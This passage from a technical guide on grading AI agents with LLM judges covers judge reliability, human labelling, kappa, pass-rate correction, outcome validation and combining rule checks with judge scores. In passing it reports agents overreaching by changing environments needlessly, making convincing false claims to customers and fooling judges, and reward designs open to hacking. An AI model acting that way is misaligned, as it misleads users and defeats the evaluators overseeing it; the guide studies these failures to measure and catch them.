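| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |

A prompt that improves one judge can harm another, so an evaluator who changes the model should test the prompt again. In the coding part of this test, the strict prompt helped the two weakest judges most, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points. That loss makes this conclusion safer than the one Peng and colleagues draw, that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The coding part had only about 170 items, so changes of a few points may be noise.

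Putting several criteria into one call saves money because the judge reads the trajectory only once. On research reports, this *batching* had little effect on accuracy. On coding trajectories, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The evidence in a coding run is scattered across tool calls, edits and repairs, and the judge has to find it for several criteria at once.

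The OSWorld-Pro judge seems to contradict this, since it answers questions about every step in one call and its results on completed subgoals are still close to people's. But it uses newer models, and its subgoals follow one another, so the agent's progress on one helps the judge assess the next. Separate criteria may not be linked in this way. The airline's judge has only three questions because rules handle the other five, so the airline may well be able to afford a separate call for each question on every run.

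Asking the judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer also helps, because it reduces random errors. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the gain came within three to five votes, and coding gained more than research. If a judge gets a particular item right 80% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But voting makes the judge more likely to be wrong on items it usually gets wrong. If it gets an item right only 20% of the time, a majority of three is right only about 10% of the time.

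Using different models may correct more of those consistent mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar scores on RuVerBench, but the overlap between their errors averaged only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding and lenient about research, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge that is strict on one task will be strict on another.

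### Variation from day to day

The same judge can give the same run different verdicts on different days, partly because the model's output varies randomly. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that their judge's average macro-F1 differed by no more than 0.6% when they repeated the evaluation three times, and they then ran each judge only once to save money. But individual verdicts can change while the average stays steady, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Those changes matter to anyone using the verdicts to pick particular runs.

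Scores can also shift when a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name, or when someone makes a small edit to the prompt or the code that prepares the trajectory. The evaluator should record the exact model version, prompt and settings, and regularly regrade a fixed set of labelled runs with the judge.

Comparing verdicts item by item reveals more than comparing two averages. With 200 fresh items and 90% agreement, chance can move the average agreement by about four points either way. Regrading the same 200 items shows which verdicts changed. If the judge has shifted, the evaluator has to regrade the older agents before comparing them with new ones, because an apparent improvement may otherwise come from the change in the judge.

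### Collecting human labels

The labelled runs should resemble the runs that the judge will grade, and include enough good and bad ones to estimate the judge's errors on each. For a recall of about 83%, the margin of error is roughly seven points either way with 100 good runs, and more than twice that with 20.

Labelling agents' work is slow. Peng and colleagues' items took about 500 hours of work, or about 12 minutes each. Wang and colleagues' annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on a single task because they labelled every step.

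At least two people should label each run without seeing each other's answers. Their agreement shows how clear the question is. RuVerBench's two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.808, and settled their disagreements by going back to the evidence. Ning and colleagues had only one person label each of their 100 runs, so their kappa of 0.89 can't be compared with agreement between people on the same runs.

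The annotators should also work without seeing the judge's verdict. Rosset and colleagues had people label the 106 web runs without the Universal Verifier's verdict, then showed them its verdict and scores and asked whether they agreed. Kappa for outcomes rose from 0.39 to 0.63. About 17% of the annotators' outcome verdicts changed, nearly all from success to failure.

Some of those changes were probably corrections, since the judge had pointed to failures that people could then check. Others may have been deference to the judge, and the kappa can't show which were which. Even in the first stage, the annotators saw the judge's rubric, though not its scores, and the rubric may have drawn their attention to the same points. A cleaner method is to show each disputed run to another person with both verdicts and their reasons, without revealing which verdict came from the judge.

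Rosset and colleagues' main claim, that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, has much weaker support from blind labels than from informed ones. For outcomes, kappa between annotators was between 0.53 and 0.57. The Verifier's headline kappa with people was 0.58, rising to 0.63 with informed labels and falling to 0.39 with blind labels.

Finally, the evaluator should set aside some labelled runs and not use them until the judge is finished. Rosset and colleagues tested 32 versions of their judge against 140 runs that they had labelled themselves, so its kappa of 0.64 on those runs partly reflects the tuning. Its kappa of 0.58 on runs that an outside company labelled is a fairer measure. The risk of overstating agreement grows with fewer labelled runs and more rounds of tuning.

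### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two raters each pass 90% of runs at random without reading them. They both pass a run 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of runs. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes a run. For the two random raters, both are 0.82, so kappa is 0.

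The Universal Verifier's results show that percentage agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions. It agreed with people on 88% of the outside company's runs and 81% of Rosset and colleagues' own, but its kappa was lower on the outside company's runs (0.58 against 0.64). The published error rates imply that people passed only about 18 of the 106 outside runs, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them about 83% of the time.

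High agreement about rare events needs the same caution. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, used judges to detect overreach by coding agents, such as changing the computer's setup without need. Three people labelled each of 200 runs, and the majority decided. The agreement of each judge with that majority was:

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
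|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Did it make needless changes to the environment? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Did it fail to follow the instructions? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

In one of their experiments, Gemini 3 Flash found wasted resources in about 7% of one agent's runs and 14% of another's. If the labelled runs were similar, a judge that never reported waste would agree with people about 90% of the time, so 93.5% agreement is less impressive than it looks.

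Kappa depends on how common good runs are, so kappas from datasets with different success rates are hard to compare. A judge that passes 90% of good runs and 10% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the runs are good, but 0.43 if only 5% are. An evaluator should also publish the judge's recall and the share of bad runs it passes, since a reader can calculate the other measures from these and the success rate.

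### Comparing published results

The results vary widely with the question that the judge has to answer. Each row of this table should be read across, because the measures differ:

| What the judge decides | Source | Measure | Best or main judge | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a research report meets one criterion | Peng and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Whether a coding run meets one criterion | Peng and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 89.4 | 90.5 |
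| Whether a phone agent met one criterion, given the answers | Ning and colleagues | Kappa | 0.89 | None |
| Whether a desktop agent completed a subgoal | Wang and colleagues | Agreement | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Whether a step moved a subgoal forward | Wang and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether a web agent achieved the user's goal | Rosset and colleagues | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.53–0.57 |
| How well a web agent carried out the task | Rosset and colleagues | Kappa | 0.43 | 0.36–0.45 |
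| Whether a coding agent followed its instructions | Do and colleagues | Agreement | 72.0% | None |

Narrow criteria get high agreement figures partly because they are easier to judge. The judge has one thing to look for, and in iPrefBench it also has the answer. Do and colleagues give a similar explanation for their low figure on instruction following, which requires the judge to track all the actions in a long log and work out their combined effect.

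But the benchmark builders also removed many of the cases on which people would disagree. Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including any that called for a subjective preference. Ning and colleagues edited the user's history wherever it gave mixed evidence of a preference. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose goals got full marks for clarity. Agreement is likely to be lower on criteria that haven't been cleaned up in this way.

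The question "Did the agent achieve the user's goal?" leaves far more room for disagreement. If a user asks for a table through one booking site and the agent uses another, some people will call it a success and others won't. Even experts' labels depend on the guidelines they follow. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that experts in Lù and colleagues' study had marked as successful, and rejected 8 of them under their own definition of success.

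High agreement on each criterion also doesn't show that the criteria cover everything important. A rubric for the flight change might not check for false statements, and a judge could then match people on every criterion even when the agent misled the customer. To find such gaps, the evaluator should also ask people for an overall verdict, then read the runs that met every criterion but that the annotators called bad.

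The human scores in RuVerBench are somewhat generous, because the annotators' own labels went into the answer key and both groups counted as right wherever they agreed. People agreed only weakly about how well web agents carried out their tasks. When agreement is that weak, matching it is a low standard for a judge, and the evaluator would do better to clarify the guidelines before improving the judge.

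A judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still err mostly in one direction. On Rosset and colleagues' own 140 runs, the Universal Verifier passed only 1% of the runs that people had failed but rejected 32% of those they had passed. These figures imply that people passed about 58% of the runs and the judge about 40%, so the judge's success rate is about 18 percentage points too low.

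### Correcting a reported pass rate

If the evaluator knows a judge's error rates, they can correct the success rate that it reports. Let *p* be the true success rate and *q* the share of runs that the judge passes. TPR, the true positive rate, is the judge's recall. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of bad runs that it passes. The judge's passes are the good runs it recognises plus the bad runs it lets through:

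$$q = p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 web runs, the GPT-4o judge passed 35.7% of all runs. It passed 83.1% of the good runs (its recall) and 15.4% of the bad ones. The corrected success rate is (0.357 − 0.154) / (0.831 − 0.154), or 30%, which was the true rate in that example.

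The formula assumes that the judge makes errors on the new agent's runs at the same rates as on the labelled ones. Suppose the new agent's false claims are more convincing, so the judge passes 25% of its bad runs instead of 15.4%. If the agent succeeds on 30% of its runs, the judge will pass about 42%. Correcting with the old error rates will lower that figure only to 40%.

We can test this assumption with Rosset and colleagues' figures. On the outside company's runs, all by Fara-7B, the Universal Verifier passed 69% of good runs and 8% of bad ones. On WebVoyager's tasks, it passed 37.9% of Fara-7B's runs and 71.0% of GPT-5's. The correction raises Fara-7B's rate to 49%, well below the 74.6% that WebVoyager's own judge reported, but it raises GPT-5's to 103%, which is impossible. The 69% may be an underestimate, since it comes from only about 18 good runs, or the judge may pass a larger share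 of good runs when GPT-5 does these tasks.

Even when the assumption holds, the correction makes the estimate less precise. It divides by the gap between TPR and FPR, so the closer the two are, the more it magnifies any random error. Suppose the evaluator estimates the GPT-4o judge's error rates from 100 labelled runs, 30 of them good, and then uses the judge to grade 1,000 runs by a new agent. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 6 points, roughly as large as the bias the correction removes.

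If those 100 labelled runs were a random sample of the new agent's runs, the evaluator could simply report the share that people passed, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. The correction is more useful when an evaluator must report on many agents and can't collect 100 labels for each. Even then, a few dozen labels from every new agent are worth collecting, because they can reveal a large change in the judge's error rates.

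## Testing judge scores against later outcomes

Kappa and the corrected pass rate both use people's verdicts as the ground truth. That works only if people can tell from a run's record whether the work served its purpose. If they can't, a judge may agree with them because both make the same mistake. To check for such shared mistakes, the evaluator has to compare the judge's scores with what happened after the run.

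### When judges and raters share a preference

The risk is easiest to see in web design, where companies routinely measure outcomes. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and measures which version leads more visitors to buy or sign up. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gave a Gemini 3 Flash judge screenshots from 330 finished tests and asked which version had won. The judge's kappa with the real winners was 0.14. On the tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.11, which could be due to chance.

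Dooskin also ran a second judge on 159 of the tests, and had 15 experienced practitioners predict the winners of 50 tests:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the real winners | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the real winners | 0.18 |
| Practitioners with each other | 0.53 |
| Practitioners with the real winners | −0.03 |

The judges agreed with each other far more than with the outcomes, and so did the practitioners. Dooskin attributes this to design folklore that both the models and the practitioners have learned. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't report how often the judges agreed with the practitioners.

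Extra votes didn't fix the problem. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from one judge carried about as much information as two independent votes. When the judge's votes were unanimous, it gave the same answer in a second experiment on all 31 tests that the experiments shared. But on 33 unanimous predictions that Dooskin had set aside for a final check, the judge was right 75.8% of the time. Always choosing the new version would have been right 93.9% of the time.

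Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells predictions of this kind, though most of these results are unfavourable to its product. Guessing visitors' behaviour from two screenshots is much harder than reading a log to see whether an agent booked the right flight, so judges that score agents may predict outcomes much better. High agreement between raters isn't enough to show that they do.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a similar pattern in chat answers. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Across eight models, its scores correlated at 0.81 with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks whose questions have known answers. With so few models, though, the true correlation with LiveBench could plausibly be anywhere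 from about −0.3 to 0.9.

Their experiments on individual answers are more convincing. They took one model's answers, altered all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Drop in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

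The airline agent's false remark about seats is the same kind of error, a single wrong fact in an otherwise polite message, so a judge like this one would lower the message's score only slightly.

Feuer and colleagues also compared models before and after training on preference data. One model's judge score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its accuracy on world knowledge fell from 23.6% to 21.8%. But its safety score rose by 5 points, so their summary claim that judge preferences "do not correlate" with measured qualities is too strong. The study also used judges from 2023 and 2024, and a benchmark with known answers measures whether an answer is correct, not whether it helped anyone.

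### Choosing an outcome label

For an agent, the outcome label might be one of these:

| Outcome label | When the evaluator learns it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The project's maintainers merged the code | Days or weeks later | They may have rewritten it first |
| The record is still correct after a week | After seven days | Someone else may have corrected it |
| The customer filed a complaint | Weeks later | Many unhappy customers never complain |
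| The agent crossed a boundary, such as reading another customer's file | When someone audits the logs | The logs may not cover every system |

The label needs an exact definition and a waiting period. For the flight change, "never disputed the charge" has to become something like "had not disputed the charge after 60 days". The airline may need a second label for boundary violations, since a customer can be happy with a change that broke the fare rules.

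Even a well-defined label can reflect things other than the quality of the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests (proposed code changes), in which a contributor's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, in which merging was a weak indicator of later code quality. An evaluator who cares about lasting quality could add a later label, such as whether anyone reverted the change within 90 days.

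*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analyses 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents, 717 of which the researchers inspected by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejections were clear failures by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason. A judge that passed good code will look wrong if maintainers ignored that code. Of the merged requests, 15.4% needed explicit help from a reviewer, who deserves some of the credit.

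Such noise makes any judge look less accurate than it is. It can also distort comparisons between agents if it affects some more than others. The same study found that different agents tend to work in different kinds of project, so an agent used mostly in projects with slow, formal review could have a lower merge rate for that reason alone.

### Running the test

The evaluator can test a judge against outcomes in six steps:

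1. Fix the judge's model and prompt, the outcome label and the waiting period.
2. Assign incoming tasks to the agents at random, so that no agent gets the easier ones.
3. Score each run as soon as it ends, and store the score.
4. When the waiting period is over, record the outcome without looking at the score.
5. Sort the runs into score bands, and plot the share of good outcomes in each band, separately for each agent.
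6. Rank the agents by judge score and by outcome, and compare the two rankings.

The judge has to score the run before anyone knows the outcome, because a record that includes the customer's complaint reveals the outcome. The score must also not influence the outcome. If the airline has staff repair every low-scoring change, the outcomes of those runs will reflect the repairs. During the test, the airline can hide the scores from staff or exempt a random sample of low-risk runs from repair.

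If the judge is useful, the share of good outcomes will rise from each score band to the next. But it can also rise because agents both score well and succeed on easy requests, so the evaluator should check whether higher scores still go with better outcomes among requests of the same type. Each band also needs enough runs. With 100 runs and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

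Comparing rankings takes many agents as well as many runs. With three agents, a judge that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six.

### Passing tests and merging code

METR has twice compared unit test results with human decisions about whether the code was good enough to merge. Neither study scored the code with an LLM judge, but the same design would work for one.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's submissions, and none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, which is too few to estimate reliably how often passing code is mergeable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that the four would need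 another 26 minutes of work each on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task.

In a second, larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models, without telling them who or what had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate to expect from an agent, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

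After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon under both standards:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
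|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second by the tests but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. But these horizons are rough because the tasks covered a narrow range of lengths, so METR relies only on the overall gap, not on the order of the models.

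The measured gap may be somewhat too large. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but OpenAI points out that tests from pull requests can be too strict. In a small check, METR found a wrongly rejected patch on one of 27 problems, and correcting for that rate changed little. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review.

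The maintainers' decisions weren't true outcome labels either. The reviews were hypothetical and used old versions of the projects, so nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. Neither study ran an LLM judge on the same patches. A judge with a rubric for documentation, tests and style might catch many of the faults that the unit tests missed, but it is unknown whether its scores would predict which patches maintainers would merge.

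### Comparisons with live results

Published comparisons of judge scores with live results are hard to find, especially for agents that complete tasks. In the closest one, from Meta, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with 27 live experiments on a conversational assistant that uses tools. The scorer was a language model trained to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. It scored each version of the assistant on 4,832 stored conversations before real users saw that version. The live experiments measured how much each version changed user engagement over seven days.

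In one batch of five experiments, 23 comparisons between versions had a clear live result. The scorer predicted the opposite result in 22 of them, all of which compared models from different capability tiers.

Li and colleagues had already built a formula that combines the score with three other facts known before launch, including whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower tier. They tested it, unchanged, on 113 comparisons from the next eight experiments:

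| | Score alone | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Clear predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Opposite to the live result | 31 | 0 |
| No clear live result | 17 | 17 |

The formula did far better, but mainly because it included each model's tier. When both models came from the same tier, the formula made 25 correct predictions and the score alone made 23. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the scorer got better at assessing what the assistant did.

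Meta also had five other automatic evaluators, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks, but Li and colleagues don't identify which were which. The best of the five had an F1 of 46.7 on a shared set of 157 comparisons, compared with 55.0 for the score alone and 72.4 for the formula. Engagement is also a doubtful sign of success, since users may return because the first answer helped or because it failed.

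Two studies of recommender systems are more encouraging, but neither shows that judge scores predict outcomes for live users. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that used a judge to keep its recommendation explanations up to standard. In a five-week live test on tens of millions of members, the explanations raised the share of sessions in which people found something to play by a relative 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test can't show whether explanations with higher judge scores work better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026), a judge ranked recommendation models in nearly the same order as an unbiased test set did, but the study involved no live users.

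A judge could also score every stored task correctly and still pick the wrong agent for live use. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users change their prompts to suit the model they are using. An offline test gives both models the same prompts, but in a live test each model receives prompts its users have learned to write for it. If the airline's customers discover that a new agent understands short requests, they may give it less detail than the stored tasks contain.

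### How a good judge can pick the wrong agent

Suppose the airline knows the outcomes of many of agent A's runs. The runs that the judge scored 8 or more out of 10 succeeded 70% of the time, and the others succeeded 20% of the time. Half of A's runs scored 8 or more, so its success rate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%.

The airline then tries agent B, and 80% of its runs score 8 or more. If the same success rates held, B would succeed 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% of the time, well ahead of A. But suppose B writes smoother explanations, and the judge gives some of its bad runs a high score as a result. If B's high-scoring runs succeed only 50% of the time, the ranking reverses:

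| | Agent A | Agent B, predicted | Agent B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs scored 8 or more | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate of those runs | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Success rate of the other runs | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall success rate | 45% | 60% | 44% |

The 15-point lead the judge predicted for B doesn't exist, so the airline would gain nothing by paying to switch to B. The one-point difference between the agents is too small to matter, and confirming it would take nearly 40,000 labelled runs of each.

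The evaluator should plot the two agents separately, because a combined plot would hide the problem. With equal numbers of runs from each agent, about 58% of the high-scoring runs would succeed, compared with 20% of the others. The judge's scores would seem to predict success well, and they do within each agent, but they can't reliably compare one agent with the other.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, offer a way to detect and correct this error. First, the evaluator uses runs with known outcomes to fit a curve *f* that converts a judge's score *S* into an expected outcome. The curve can never fall as the score rises, and it can also correct for length bias. For a new agent, the evaluator scores *n* runs, collects outcomes *Y* for a random *m* of them, and calculates:

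$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(Y_j - f(S_j)\bigr)$$

The first term is the success rate that the scores predict. The second is the average, over the labelled runs, of the actual outcome minus the predicted outcome. For agent B, the first term is 60%. If the curve predicted 60 successes in 100 labelled runs and 44 succeed, the second term is −16 points, and the estimate becomes 44%.

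Landesberg and Narayan also use the second term as a test. If it clearly differs from zero, the old curve doesn't suit the new agent, and the evaluator has to either fit a new curve or not report a success rate.

The method was tested on 4,961 chat prompts and five versions of a chat system. With labels for 5% of the answers, it ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly, and the average across all settings was 94%. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. With the method's corrections, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The curve fitted on the original system also worked for three of the other versions, but its estimate for a deliberately unhelpful version was 0.31 too high, an error the test detected.

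The outcomes in this experiment were verdicts from GPT-5, which read the same answers as the judge and may share its preferences. The results are good evidence that the statistical method works, but they don't show how well a judge's scores predict real outcomes. *AutoRefine* (2026) applies a related idea to judges of code, using workflow outcomes for calibration.

With more labels, the test can find smaller errors. With 25 labelled runs of agent B, it would miss the 16-point error more than half the time. It needs about 75 to have an 80% chance of finding it. As with the corrected pass rate, the judge's scores add little precision once B has its own labels. With 100 labels, the standard error is 4.9 points with the judge's scores and 5.0 without them.

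Agent A's outcomes can't reveal this error, however many the airline collects, because the error arises from how the judge responds to B. The airline could start by assigning a small, random share of its customers to B and waiting for their outcomes. An evaluator must collect outcome labels again for each new agent, and also whenever an existing agent gets a new model or a substantially new prompt.

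## Combining rule results and judge scores

For each run, the evaluator has a rule result, a judge score, and some idea of how often each is wrong. A published evaluation can show both results. But a developer who is choosing among several runs or training a model needs a single number, or at least a single ranking. The method of combining the rule result and judge score determines which errors affect the choice or the training.

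### Reporting the two results separately

Suppose agent A passes the airline's database check on 90% of runs and averages 0.5 from the judge, while agent B passes on 60% and averages 0.8. An equally weighted average gives both agents 0.7, even though A usually gets the booking right but handles the conversation badly, and B is pleasant but often makes the wrong change to a booking. The airline might launch A with better instructions and refuse to launch B.

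It also helps to publish how many runs passed both scorers, only one, or neither, because the separate pass rates don't determine the overlap. If the rule passes 90% of an agent's runs and the judge passes 50%, anywhere from 40% to 50% could pass both. The runs on which the scorers disagree are also worth reading. A run that passes only the rule may mean that a rule is missing, and one that passes only the judge may mean that the answer key is too strict, as with the agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence.

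### Adding the scores together

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. If *r* is the rule result (0 or 1), *s* is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and *w* is the judge's weight, then:

$$R = r + w\,s$$

At *w* = 2, a run that fails the rule but gets 0.9 from the judge scores 1.8, while a run that passes the rule and gets 0.2 scores 1.4. At *w* = 1, the same runs score 0.9 and 1.2, so the passing run wins. Every passing run is guaranteed to outrank every failing run only if *w* is below 1. At exactly 1, a failing run with a perfect judge score ties with a passing run that got 0.

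Giving the judge score more weight makes sense if the rule often fails good runs, because a high score can then offset the failed check. But an agent can also make up for a real failure by getting a high judge score.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives the judge most of the weight. It trains a world model, a language model that predicts what an environment will return after an agent acts. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and a program marks some of the predictions right or wrong. The reward weights the judge's ratings and the program's result 9 to 1. The judge sees only the prediction, so the model can't raise its score by praising itself in its reasoning. The paper says the program's check limits reward hacking. But with these weights, a prediction that fails the check still earns a higher reward than one that passes if its average rating from the judge is about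 0.6 points higher.

*Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) adds a penalty λ for breaking a guardrail:

$$R = w_v R_v + w_c R_c - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{violation}]$$

Here *R_v* averages four automatic checks, one of which compares an expert's label with the agent's decision to hand a case to a person. *R_c* is the judge's score, where "yes", "partial" and "no" are worth 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. Since even a "no" scores 0.3, the penalty λ must be greater than *w_v* + 0.7*w_c* to rank every run with a violation below every run without one. With both weights at 0.5, λ must exceed 0.85.

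### Requiring both, accepting either, or asking a person

A *gate* is a rule-based check whose failure caps or cancels the score, regardless of the judge's score. It suits requirements such as charging the right card, where a high judge score should never make up for a failure. But a gate also penalizes every good run that the rule wrongly fails.

The cost is easy to estimate from the earlier example of 1,000 web runs, 300 of them good, using the error rates of the official rules and the GPT-4o judge. If the two scorers' errors are independent:

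| The evaluator accepts a run if | Good runs accepted | Bad runs accepted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule passes it | 168 | 32 | 56% | 84% |
| The judge passes it | 249 | 108 | 83% | 70% |
| Both pass it | 139 | 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Either passes it | 278 | 135 | 93% | 67% |

Requiring a run to pass both the rules and the judge gives excellent precision, but loses more than half of the good runs if the two make errors independently. Their errors may overlap, and depending on how much they do, recall could be from 39% to 56%. An evaluator can avoid much of this loss by using only the most reliable rules as gates that a run must pass. For the airline, the card and itinerary checks would be good gates, but a string match on the agent's message would be a poor one.

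Gates can also set priorities in training more reliably than weights do. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and halving its weight changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by less than 1.5 percentage points. They then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. Under ordinary GRPO, this gate raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Both rewards were rule-based, but a judge's score for tone or clarity could be similarly easy to raise.

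*SearchArt* (2026), which trains a search agent, uses the judge as a fallback instead. If a rule confirms that the agent's answer matches the reference, the reward is 1. If the rule can't decide, perhaps because the answer uses another name for the same person, a judge compares the two answers and gives a score from 0 to 1. This recovers good answers that an exact match would reject, and the developer pays for a judge only when the rule is inconclusive. But in the paper's formula the rule can't reject an answer, so the judge's false passes get through much as they do in the "either" row of the table.

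The evaluator can also send disagreements to a person. In the table's example, the rule and the judge disagree on 269 runs. If a reviewer judged all of these correctly, the evaluator would accept 278 good runs and 5 bad ones, giving a recall of 93% and a precision of 98%. At 12 minutes a run, roughly what each RuVerBench label took, the review would take 54 hours. It would still miss the 22 good runs that both scorers rejected and the 5 bad ones that both accepted. If the scorers tend to make the same mistakes, there will be more of these errors, so the reviewer should also read a random sample of the runs on which the scorers agree.

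### Letting the judge run checks

A judge that can write and run programs can do some of the rule-based checks itself. In one test, a user asked for a letter in all capitals with at least 40 O's. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, compared two answers by reading them. It counted 23 O's in the first and 20 in the second, and decided that both had failed. A program counted 58 and 60, and also found that the second answer wasn't all in capitals.

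The program came from TIR-Judge, which Xu, Chen and colleagues trained to use Python (*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They started with small Qwen3 models and about 26,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict with the right format and working code, 0.1 for a correct verdict with a fault in either, and 0 for a wrong verdict. For requests about safety or general helpfulness, the judge received the full reward only if it did not use Python.

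The accuracies on PPE Correctness, a set of answers to questions with checkable solutions, were:

| Judge | One answer at a time | Two side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tool | 61.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with Python, no extra training | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| TIR-Judge 8B, after learning from a stronger model | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tool | 61.9% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Python, no extra training | 67.1% | 78.0% |

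Xu and colleagues conclude that training is essential, which holds for the small models. But Gemini improved with the tool without any training, although its accuracy on a separate coding benchmark fell from 53.3% to 47.9% when it scored answers one at a time. A version of TIR-Judge trained on the same data without Python did slightly better on chat and safety. The tests covered single answers, not long agent runs, and Xu and colleagues did not train a policy on the judge's scores, which they leave to future work.

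*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RewardAgent, which adds the results of separate checks to a reward model's score. One model reads the request and chooses the checks. For measurable instructions, such as a word limit, another model writes a Python test for each one and runs it. To check facts, a model picks out the claims on which two answers differ and looks for evidence. The reward model's score and the check results all have a weight of 1 in the total.

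Using GPT-4o mini for its checks, RewardAgent averaged 72.5% accuracy on three benchmarks of paired answers, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. When the researchers replaced the Python tests with a direct score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the benchmark of measurable instructions fell from 75.5% to 60.4%. Most of the gain on that benchmark therefore came from running the tests, not from adding a second model's score. Web search didn't improve fact-checking, and the overall average was 2.2 points lower with it.

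The airline could give its judge a read-only copy of the database, so that the judge could write a program to count the later flights with free seats. But that program can be wrong, and the judge may write a different one for the next run. If the judge keeps writing the same check, the evaluator should review it and make it a permanent rule. The programs should also run in isolation, because the judge writes them after reading the agent's output.

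### Ranking runs within the rule's groups

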